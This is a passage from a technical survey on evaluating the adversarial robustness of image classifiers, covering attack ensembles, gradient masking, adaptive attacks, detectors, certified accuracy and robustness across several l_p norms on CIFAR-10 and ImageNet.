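Suppose the attack finds l_∞ distances of 0, 3/255, 6/255, 10/255 and 14/255 for five images. The model already misclassifies the first image without any perturbation, so clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255. The attack may miss a smaller perturbation, so the whole curve, like a single score, is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

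Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine several minimum-norm attacks and take the smallest distance any of them finds for each image. One of the attacks adapts APGD to search for this minimum by shrinking the permitted radius after each success and widening it after each failure. They measure computation in queries, where one query is one forward or backward pass through the network. Their procedure starts with an empty combination and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the combined result most per query. They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

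At the standard budgets, the new combinations were stronger than AutoAttack on average under l_2 but slightly weaker under l_∞. With 12,000 queries per image, they matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test models under l_2, lowering robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. For one ImageNet model trained against l_∞ attacks, they lowered l_2 robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. Under l_∞, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models, and AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average. AutoAttack's l_∞ figures for ordinary adversarially trained models therefore look close to the best that current gradient attacks can do. Its l_2 figures can be several points too high for models trained for another norm.

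The new combinations also make the number of queries predictable. AutoAttack's number varies with the model's robustness, because it stops attacking an image once it has fooled the model. It used 192 queries per image on a model with no l_∞ robustness and 6,691 on one of the most robust.

Model rankings can change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l_2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under l_∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for an ideal model that matches the best model in the pool on every image.

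This removes the choice of ε, but the area includes budgets large enough to change the correct label, so a model can rank higher by keeping an answer that is no longer correct. The curve is more useful than the area because a reader can look only at budgets where people still recognise the images. Scionis and colleagues also acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks, so it cannot fairly test a defence that makes gradients less useful to an attacker.

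### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking means hiding the gradient without removing the harmful perturbations. A defence that rounds pixel values does this, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, but a slightly larger one can still cause an error.

Several results suggest that an attack has failed and that the model is not as robust as it looks:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
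|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attacks | The white-box attacker has the same information and more, so it should do at least as well |
| Accuracy stays high at a huge budget | An l_∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same grey, so no CIFAR-10 model can keep more than 10% |
| Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or restarts | The search had not finished at the original setting |
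| Random noise finds errors that the attack missed at the same budget | The gradient is giving worse directions than chance |
| Perturbations made on a different model work better than those made on the model itself | The model's own gradients are unreliable |

AutoAttack checks for the first of these by printing a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this check after testing a network whose layers keep only their largest values and set the rest to zero. The network's developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the reduction. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the measured accuracy to 7.40%.

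Repeating a standard attack is a simple form of adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence being tested. Usually the evaluator also has to find the component that blocks the gradient and work around it. One method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence when computing the network's answer but replaces the blocking component with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For a defence that rounds pixels, the evaluator can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding. Another method is to attack a related model that lacks the component and try the resulting images on the defended model.

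RobustBench has results from both methods for defences that add a component to an existing robust model:

| Component added | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block (CIFAR-10) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the current leader (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model (CIFAR-10) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
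| MeanSparse (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse flattens small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. A neural ODE block processes features by solving a differential equation, here one designed to pull slightly altered inputs back to the same result. Under AutoAttack, each addition appears to raise robust accuracy by one to five points. But under the adaptive attack, every modified model scores lower than the original. An evaluator who relied on AutoAttack would have concluded that all four changes were improvements and put a MeanSparse model at the top of the leaderboard.

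AutoAttack's warning is not enough to prevent this. RobustBench marks the neural ODE entry as potentially unreliable, but none of the three MeanSparse entries. The warning appears only when Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks, so a component that weakens all four attacks at once may not trigger it.

Adaptive attacks have no standard procedure, and their quality depends on who designs them. Croce and colleagues cite a 2020 study that re-examined defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and broke many of those defences with new ones. A developer who wants the defence to succeed may also stop searching for attacks too early, which is a good reason to have someone else run the test.

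### Purification and randomised defences

Some defences act on each image at test time, and their developers often present them as independent of the attack because they involve no training on attacked images. The best-known example is diffusion purification, which uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The defence adds noise to the incoming image, which is meant to drown out any adversarial change. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

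The claim of independence applies only to training. An attacker who knows about the purifier can search for a perturbation that survives it, so the evaluator has to attack the purifier and the classifier together. Doing this well takes a lot of compute and memory, because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, each of which runs a large network, and all the intermediate results have to be stored. Approximating the gradient takes less compute and memory, but it weakens the attack and so raises the measured robust accuracy.

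Randomness adds a further difficulty, because the same image follows a different path each time. An attacker who computes one gradient may learn only how to beat one draw of the noise. The usual answer is Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over K draws r_1 to r_K:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_k}(x),y\big).$$

The average is noisy when K is small, so the evaluator should raise K until robust accuracy stops falling. Croce and colleagues warn that even this may not be enough.

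If a model's answer varies from run to run, its robust accuracy depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose a classifier has a 90% chance of getting an attacked image right on each run, independently of the others. If the attacker can submit the image ten times, the chance that the classifier is right every time is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A report on a randomised defence should therefore include the number of tries the attacker had.

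The randomised version of AutoAttack uses the two APGD attacks with averaged gradients and leaves out FAB and Square Attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiffPure, a prominent diffusion purifier, has a robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 under this test. That figure, which would put DiffPure close to the best adversarially trained models, is a loose upper bound, because Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim showed in 2023 that PGD attacks adapted to purification bring DiffPure well below its published figure.

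Habibi and colleagues report a higher score, 76.63%, for their own randomised defence. Its internal units behave like oscillators that influence their neighbours, and they start from random states each time the network runs. The defence uses neither purification nor adversarial training. The researchers averaged the gradient over 20 random draws and repeated the experiment with five separately trained models, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.76 points.

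The number is higher than any on the RobustBench leaderboard, but Habibi and colleagues say it is not directly comparable with the leaderboard results because the tests differ. They also ran Square Attack, attacks generated on another network, and PGD with between 10 and 100 steps, which are the right checks for gradient masking. Further testing is worthwhile because increasing the dimension of each oscillator from two to four improved clean accuracy but sharply reduced robust accuracy. This may be a real property of the architecture, or the smaller oscillators may be harder to attack with gradients. An adaptive attack aimed at the oscillators could help distinguish these explanations.

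### Detectors and the option to refuse

A detector is meant to recognise attacked images and reject them instead of labelling them. Measuring how many classifier-fooling images the detector catches does not test it against an attacker who knows about it. That attacker would look for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector, for instance by adding the detector's score to the loss. *Provable Adversarial Detection* describes earlier detectors as heuristics that adaptive attackers routinely get past.

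Its own detector relies partly on a secret bit, which determines whether it rounds each pixel value up or down to a nearby prime number. For example, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares an image's neighbours in this rounded space with its neighbours in the classifier's feature space, on the theory that an attack disturbs the two sets of neighbours differently.

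Keeping the bits secret gives the attacker less information than RobustBench does, so the results are not comparable with white-box ones unless the evaluator also tests an attacker who has the bits. The guarantees also depend on statistical assumptions. For example, one supporting result shows that two images rarely round to the same values if the images are independent of each other and the pixels within each image are also independent. But an attacked image is almost identical to its original, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly related.

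When a model can reject images, "accuracy" has several possible meanings. Consider an invented test with 1,000 images:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Rejected or mislabelled before any attack | 100 |
| Correct and accepted under every attack tried | 450 |
| Correct at first, but the attacker can force a rejection and nothing worse | 200 |
| Correct at first, but the attacker can force an accepted wrong answer | 250 |

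Clean accuracy is 90%, counting any rejection of an unaltered image as a mistake. Robust accuracy is 65% if rejecting an attacked image counts as a success, and 45% if only the correct label does. The 65% figure suits a system that can pass rejected images to a person, such as one that screens uploaded documents. The 45% figure is more relevant for a car that has to respond to a road sign immediately, because an attacker who can force a rejection has already done damage. RobustBench scores count only correct labels, so they are comparable with the 45% figure.

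The evaluator must also use the same rejection threshold for clean and attacked images. A detector that rejects every image catches every attack but has a clean accuracy of zero. With separate thresholds, a developer could hide this trade-off by reporting clean accuracy at a lenient threshold and robust accuracy at a strict one.

Florian Tramèr gave a short argument for doubting very strong detection results. Suppose a model with a detector accepts an image and labels it correctly, and accepts no wrong answer within distance ε of it. We can then build a classifier without a reject option that searches all points within ε/2 of its input, finds one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that point. If an attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2, the search will find an accepted point, because the original image is within range. Any accepted point it finds is within ε of the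 original, so its label is correct.

The new classifier is therefore robust to changes of up to ε/2. It would be far too slow to use, but a detector robust at 8/255 still implies a classifier robust at 4/255 with at least the same accuracy. If a detector's score would imply a classifier much better than any that researchers have built, the attack on the detector was probably weak.

### What a certificate adds

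Certified accuracy counts only the images for which a proof, or certificate, rules out any successful perturbation, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;R(f)\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

One way to obtain such a proof is to track ranges of values through the network. If a pixel is 0.50 and the l_∞ budget is 0.03, its range is 0.47 to 0.53. The evaluator then computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no attack within the budget can succeed. The computed ranges are usually wider than the values the network can produce, so the method can fail to certify an image that is robust. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often underestimate robustness badly, especially when the developer did not train the model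 with certification in mind.

Some randomised defences come with certificates as well. In randomised smoothing, the model labels many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and returns the most common answer. If one label has probability p > 1/2 under noise of standard deviation σ, no l_2 change smaller than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer, where Φ^{-1} is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. The evaluator estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee carries a small stated chance of error. It does not depend on the quality of any attack, which is why the RobustBench guide exempts defences like this from its general doubts about randomisation.

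For one model on the CIFAR-10 l_∞ leaderboard, a certificate and an attack together determine robust accuracy almost exactly. Its developers trained it for certification and can prove a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%. AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 32.64%, so only about 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. The tradeoff is a low clean accuracy of 44.73%. A certificate also applies only to the norm and budget in the proof, although researchers have begun to train for certificates under several norms. RobustBench lists no certificate for the model at the top of the leaderboard, so 73.71% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy on those test images.

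## Measuring robustness to several norms at once

An attacker who cannot fool a model with small l_∞ changes can try l_1 or l_2 changes instead. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on l_∞ attacks alone and measured 50.7% robust accuracy under l_∞ attacks. Its accuracy was only 16.0% under l_1 attacks, and 15.6% when the attacker could use whichever of l_1, l_2 and l_∞ worked on each image.

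### Why no norm covers the others

At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, each of these changes is within one limit and over the other two:

| Change to the 3,072 colour values | l_1 size (limit 12) | l_2 size (limit 0.5) | l_∞ size (limit 8/255, or 0.031) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | **0.031** |
| Twelve of them from 0 to 1 | **12** | 3.46 | 1 |
| One by 0.04 and the rest by 0.0089 | 27.4 | **0.49** | 0.04 |

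Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give the general condition. For inputs with d values and two norms with p < q, neither ball contains the other if

$$\epsilon_q<\epsilon_p<d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\epsilon_q.$$

For p < q, neither the l_p ball nor the l_q ball contains the other when ε_q < ε_p < ε_q · d^(1/p − 1/q), where ε_p and ε_q are the budgets and d is the number of input values. The left inequality comes from changes to a single value, which have the same size in every norm. The right inequality comes from changes spread evenly over all d values, whose l_p size is d^(1/p − 1/q) times their l_q size. For l_2 and l_∞ on CIFAR-10, the condition is met, since 0.031 < 0.5 < 1.74. If an evaluator lowers the l_∞ budget to 2/255, the right-hand figure drops to 0.43 and the condition fails. The l_∞ ball then lies inside the l_2 ball,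 so testing it adds nothing to the union.

### Union accuracy

Let r_{i,p} be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under every change within the l_p budget, and 0 otherwise. Union accuracy is

$$U(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{r_{i,1},\,r_{i,2},\,r_{i,\infty}\}.$$

In practice, the evaluator attacks the same images under each norm, saves the result for every image, and counts the images that survive all the attacks. The separate accuracies are not enough. Here are two invented models tested on ten images:

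| Attack | Images model A gets right | Images model B gets right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 | 60% for both |
| l_2 | 1 to 7 | 4 to 10 | 70% for both |
| l_∞ | 1 to 5 | 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 | 50% for both |
| Any of the three | 1 to 5 | None | 50% for A, 0% for B |

If A_1, A_2 and A_∞ are the separate accuracies, all they establish is that

$$\max\{0,\;A_1+A_2+A_\infty-2\}\;\le\;U\;\le\;\min\{A_1,A_2,A_\infty\}.$$

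Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest separate accuracy, because an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. It is lowest when the attacks fool the model on different images. The error rates here are 40%, 30% and 50%, which add up to more than 100%, so the attacks together could fool the model on every image and reduce union accuracy to 0%. With separate accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80%, the error rates add up to only 45%, so union accuracy would be between 55% and 80%.

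*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024), a revision of the certified-training paper by Jiang and Singh, splits the union error for two norms into the error under the more damaging attack and the share of images that survive that attack but fail under the other one. Training only against the more damaging attack reduces the first part but can increase the second.

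Trained models are usually much closer to model A than to model B. One of the CIFAR-10 models that Jiang and Singh list scores 45.7% for l_∞, 66.0% for l_2 and 48.6% for l_1. Its union accuracy is 44.0%, so the attacks mostly succeed on the same images. With those three scores, union accuracy could have been anywhere from 0% to 45.7%, and would have been about 15% if the three results were independent. Union accuracy can fall further below the lowest separate accuracy. For one of Maini and colleagues' models, the lowest separate accuracy was 39.4% and union accuracy was 34.9%.

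### A setting where no model can resist both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in one simple setting, robustness to l_∞ attacks and robustness to l_1 attacks are incompatible. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

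The feature x_0 is a strong clue to the label, and each of the other features is a weak one. Suppose d is 10,000 and α is 2, so η is 0.02. A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, because its standard deviation is 50 times η. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

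The attacker has either an l_∞ budget of 2η, here 0.04, or an l_1 budget of 2. With the l_∞ budget, the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. This moves their mean from 0.02y to −0.02y, so they indicate the wrong label, while x_0 stays the same. With the l_1 budget, the attacker uses the whole budget to reverse the sign of x_0. A classifier that relies on x_0 resists the l_∞ attack but fails under the l_1 attack, and the reverse is true of a classifier that sums the weak features.

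The proof rules out any more complex combination of the two. After the l_∞ attack, an input with label +1 has a strong feature that still favours +1 and weak features that now favour −1. An input with label −1 looks the same after the l_1 attack, since its strong feature now favours +1 and its weak features still favour −1. The two kinds of input have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, even though their correct labels differ.

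Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on inputs like these, and b the probability that it answers +1 on the mirror-image inputs, where the strong feature favours −1 and the weak ones favour +1. Its accuracies under the two attacks are then

$$A_\infty=\tfrac12(1+a-b),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12(1+b-a),\qquad A_\infty+A_1=1.$$

The average of the two accuracies is therefore at most 50% for every classifier, which is no better than always answering +1. Union accuracy cannot be higher than this average.

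The theorem depends on budgets exactly large enough to reverse each group of clues, and Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data. It shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that one is unavoidable for photographs. People can still recognise most photographs altered within the usual budgets, so a classifier that resists attacks under all three norms presumably exists.

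Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments show a trade-off in practice. They used budgets of 4/255 for l_∞ and about 7.8 for l_1. Separate models reached 71.0% under l_∞ and 66.2% under l_1, so a single model that matched both could have had a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The best model they trained on both attacks reached 61.1%. It was 100% accurate on its training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. They suggest that such models may memorise more because they fail to learn features that are robust to both attacks.

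### A false success on MNIST

Training on several norms can also mask a model's gradients. Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST models with budgets of 10 for l_1, 2 for l_2 and 0.3 for l_∞. Models trained on a single norm reached 78.5%, 71.8% and 91.1% accuracy, respectively, under attacks in that norm. The best model trained on all three had a union accuracy of 52.4%, which gradient attacks alone would have overestimated.

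The cause is in the first layer. Most MNIST pixels are 0 (black) or 1 (white). A model trained on l_∞ attacks learns units that ignore pixel values below 0.3, so an l_∞ attack can't activate them on black pixels. An l_1 or l_2 attack can activate them because it may raise a few pixels well above 0.3. But the gradient through these units is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD can't use it to find which pixels to raise.

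Under l_2 PGD, the l_∞-trained model scored 78.1%, higher than the l_2-trained model's 74.7%. The Boundary Attack, which uses the model's predictions but not its gradients, reduced the l_∞-trained model's accuracy to 14.0%. Models trained on all three norms learned the same thresholds. The one with 52.4% union accuracy scored 75.7% under l_2 PGD and 59.7% under the Boundary Attack.

Gradient masking also occurs on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues' model trained only on l_1 PGD held up reasonably well against that attack, but its l_1 accuracy fell to 7.9% when they added attacks that use no gradients. An evaluator therefore needs at least one gradient-free attack for each norm. Masking in a single norm can inflate union accuracy, because images vulnerable only in that norm are counted as robust.

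Standard l_1 PGD is also weak because the steepest l_1 step puts the whole change into the one colour value with the largest gradient, so an attack with 20 steps alters at most 20 values. Tramèr and Boneh's replacement, SLIDE, moves a chosen fraction of the values at once, such as the 1% with the largest gradients. It skips values that are already at 0 or 1 and cannot move further.

### How developers train for several norms

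The main training schemes differ in which attacked images they use:

| Scheme | Attacked images used to update the model |
|---|---|
| AVG | One version of each image per norm, with the losses averaged |
| MAX | For each image, only the version with the highest loss |
| MSD | One version of each image, from an attack that can switch norms at every step |
| SAT | Versions from one norm at a time, drawn at random |
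| E-AT | Versions from l_1 or l_∞, drawn at random, and none from l_2 |
| RAMP | The worse of two norms, usually l_1 and l_∞, with a penalty when the model's outputs for them differ |

Tramèr and Boneh introduced AVG and MAX. AVG lowers the average error over the norms, while MAX targets the union error directly. Both run three separate attacks, each within its own norm ball.

Maini and colleagues designed MSD (multi steepest descent) to search the whole union with one attack. It takes one step from the current perturbation in the steepest direction for each norm and projects each result onto that norm's ball. It then keeps the one of the three results with the highest loss and repeats from there. A perturbation can therefore start with l_∞ steps and continue with l_1 steps, which none of the separate attacks would do.

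RAMP starts from an observation about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned an l_∞-robust model on l_1 attacks for a single pass through the data, it lost much of its l_∞ robustness. To prevent this, RAMP adds a penalty to the MAX loss:

$$L=L_{\max}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

L_KL measures how much the model's output probabilities for the l_1 version of an image differ from those for the l_∞ version. It includes only images that the model classifies correctly under l_∞, so training on it moves the l_1 predictions towards correct l_∞ predictions. When training from scratch, RAMP also trains on clean images in the ordinary way, but keeps only the parts of the clean-image updates that point in a similar direction to the adversarial updates.

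Jiang and Singh compared the schemes on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. They tested at the usual budgets with AutoAttack. Each figure is an average over five training runs. The column with the mean of the three norms is calculated from their results.

| Scheme | Clean | l_∞ | l_2 | l_1 | Mean of the three norms | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 |
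| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 53.4 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 54.6 | 42.4 |
| RAMP (λ = 5) | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 53.4 | 44.6 |

RAMP has the highest union accuracy and, by a small margin, the lowest mean. SAT's mean is 0.8 points higher than MAX's, but its union accuracy is 3.6 points lower. Extra l_1 robustness raises the mean even on images where an l_∞ attack already succeeds, so the mean cannot replace union accuracy when the attacker may choose the norm.

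RAMP's lead of 0.6 points over MAX is no larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which is 0.6 or 0.7 points for both methods. With λ = 2, RAMP's union accuracy is 44.0%, the same as MAX's, but its clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. One pass through the training data took 157 seconds with RAMP, 219 with MAX and 78 with E-AT. For this network, RAMP is better seen as a faster way to match MAX's robustness than as a clear improvement on it.

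The ranking of the schemes also varies between studies and datasets. In Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, AVG 40.6% and MAX 34.9%. In Jiang and Singh's table, MAX is level with MSD and AVG comes last. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues measured 58.4% for MSD, 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG. MAX was also hard to tune on MNIST, where only about a tenth of the settings they tried gave more than 40%. A developer who reports a gain over MAX should therefore say how much effort went into tuning MAX.

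Training time matters more as the number of attacks grows. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned models on 21 attacks, including the three norms. AVG took about 47,000 seconds and random sampling about 2,400. Their own method took about as long as random sampling. It also uses one attack at a time, but favours attacks that have recently improved the model's robustness most. Their main comparison reports averages over attacks and not union accuracy, so it does not show which model would best resist an attacker who can choose among the attacks.

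### Which norm limits the score

Union accuracy depends heavily on the budgets. Jiang and Singh retrained the ResNet-18 with RAMP for several combinations (the 8/255 row with an l_2 budget of 0.5 is the λ = 2 version):

| l_1 budget | l_2 budget | l_∞ budget | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 2/255 | **59.1** | 64.9 | 73.3 | 59.1 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 4/255 | **58.5** | 67.4 | 60.0 | 57.4 |
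| 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 | 48.4 | 66.6 | **45.5** | 44.0 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 16/255 | 32.6 | 49.8 | **25.7** | 25.0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 8/255 | 51.1 | **37.2** | 43.4 | 37.1 |

The norm with the lowest accuracy, shown in bold, limits the union accuracy. This limiting norm changes from l_1 to l_∞ as the l_∞ budget grows, and becomes l_2 when the l_2 budget rises to 1.5. A union accuracy means little without all three budgets, because a scheme that does well at one combination can do badly at another. For example, E-AT, which does not train on l_2 attacks, is within two percentage points of MAX at the usual budgets, but with an l_2 budget of 1.5 its union accuracy is 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for MAX.

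Croce and Hein's geometry helps explain why E-AT can usually ignore l_2. A linear classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary. If the l_1 and l_∞ balls around an image are both on the correct side of it, every point on a straight line between them is on that side too. The classifier is therefore safe throughout the convex hull of the two balls, which contains the balls and everything between them. The largest l_2 ball that fits inside this hull has radius

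$$r=\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}}\approx\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty},$$

where α is now the fractional part of ε_1/ε_∞. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, r is 0.61, so the l_2 ball of 0.5 fits inside. The union of the l_1 and l_∞ balls, without the space between them, has room only for an l_2 ball of 0.22. For a linear classifier, resisting l_1 and l_∞ attacks at these budgets guarantees resistance to l_2 attacks as well. An l_2 budget of 1.5 is far outside the hull, so the guarantee no longer applies. Jiang and Singh's ImageNet budgets of 255, 2 and 4/255 sit almost exactly at the limit, since r there is 2.00.

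Neural networks are only roughly linear near an image, so the space between the balls must be tested separately. Tramèr and Boneh built an attack that uses a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other on the same image. For their CIFAR-10 model trained on l_1 and l_∞, accuracy fell from 61.1% under the union of the two attacks to 58.0% under mixtures. They regard this drop as consistent with near-linear behaviour. Mixing l_∞ changes with small rotations and shifts lowered another model's accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%. Union accuracy allows the attacker only one kind of change per image, so it can overestimate robustness to an attacker who combines them.

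### Certificates for several norms

Croce and Hein also used the convex hull to prove robustness for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of images into many regions and is linear within each one. If the region around an image contains both an l_1 ball and an l_∞ ball, and the decision boundary does not cross either, the hull argument applies exactly and gives a certificate for every l_p norm with p ≥ 1.

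An ordinary network's regions are too small for this to be useful. Their training method, MMR-Universal, therefore adds a penalty whenever the edge of a region or a decision boundary comes too close to a training image in l_1 or l_∞ distance. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 2 for l_1, 0.1 for l_2 and 2/255 for l_∞. Certificates and attacks bounded the model's union accuracy between 35.4% and 36.2% on the first 1,000 test images, but its clean accuracy was only 53.0%.

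A model adversarially trained on all three norms had a higher union accuracy under attack, 42.9%, but a certified union accuracy of 0%. It was not trained for certification, so its true union accuracy is probably well above zero.

Jiang and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 models at larger l_2 and l_∞ budgets than these, though at a smaller l_1 budget. Their framework, CURE, trains on l_2 and l_∞ by computing the range of outputs that the network can produce within small boxes around attacked images. It includes certified counterparts of AVG, MAX and random sampling. It also has a version that, like RAMP, brings the results for the two norms closer together on images that the model already handles. These are its main CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of 1 for l_1, 0.5 for l_2 and 8/255 for l_∞:

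| Training | Clean | Certified l_∞ | Certified l_2 | Certified l_1 | Certified union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| l_2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE, counterpart of MAX | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| CURE, random sampling | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| CURE, full method from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE, fine-tuned from the l_∞ model | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

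The fine-tuned version has the best certified union accuracy, but it misclassifies six in ten unaltered images. Random sampling outperformed the counterpart of MAX here, the reverse of what Jiang and Singh found with ordinary adversarial training. Random sampling also beat the full method on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, by 23.5% to 22.4%.

These certified scores are not comparable with the about 44% that adversarial training reaches under AutoAttack, because the l_1 budget here is only a twelfth of the usual one. Even with this smaller budget, the best certified union accuracy is well below the uncertified scores.

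### The highest union accuracies

Larger networks and extra training data raise union accuracy considerably. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned l_∞-robust models with RAMP and tested them on all their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets, their largest network reached 53.3% union accuracy and 90.6% clean accuracy, while E-AT fine-tuning of the same model gave 51.6% union accuracy. The leading single-norm model on RobustBench scores 73.71% under l_∞, so robust accuracy is still much lower when a model must withstand all three norms.

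RAMP's best ImageNet result was 29.1%, up from 23.4% with E-AT. Accuracy under l_1 attacks limited both results. RAMP raised it from 23.8% to 30.0%, but l_∞ accuracy and clean accuracy each fell by 2.4 points.

*S2O* (2026) adds a term to RAMP's training that uses statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best union accuracy so far for a ResNet-18 at two combinations in the budget table above, the one with an l_∞ budget of 2/255 and the one with an l_2 budget of 1.5. In the 2/255 case, the l_∞ ball lies inside the l_2 ball, so that result effectively covers only two norms.

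*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a mixture of experts, which combines several networks with a router that selects which of them to use for each image. Its union accuracy over the three norms is 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 15.86% and 37.52%, and MSD scored 15.21% and 35.84%. The ImageNet-100 score isn't directly comparable to RAMP's 29.1% on full ImageNet, because choosing among 100 classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000.

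The evaluator has to attack a design like this as a whole system. Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different kind of perturbation, may be robust to neither. If one expert handles l_1 attacks and another handles l_∞ attacks, an attacker can look for a perturbation that sends the image to the wrong expert. The evaluator therefore has to compute gradients through both the router and the experts, and include gradient-free attacks in case the router masks the gradients.

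## Testing against attacks that were not used in training

A model that resists attacks under all three norms can still fail when an attacker warps the image slightly or covers it with snow. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* that robustness to one kind of attack can carry over very little to another. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on l_∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under l_∞ attacks but only 4.8% under StAdv, which warps the image by moving pixels small distances. A network trained on StAdv kept 53.9% accuracy under StAdv and 0.1% under l_∞ attacks. *TaFD* (2026) explains that l_p attacks mostly alter fine texture, while attacks that warp or recolour an image alter larger structures, so training against one kind conflicts with training against the other.

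### How ImageNet-UA builds its attacks

The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, comes with 19 attacks, 18 of them new. They all work the same way. A function A takes an image x and a set of adjustable numbers δ, and returns a distorted image A(x, δ). The budget ε limits the size of δ, which some attacks measure in l_2 and others in l_∞, so the perturbation set is

$$S_x=\{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\}.$$

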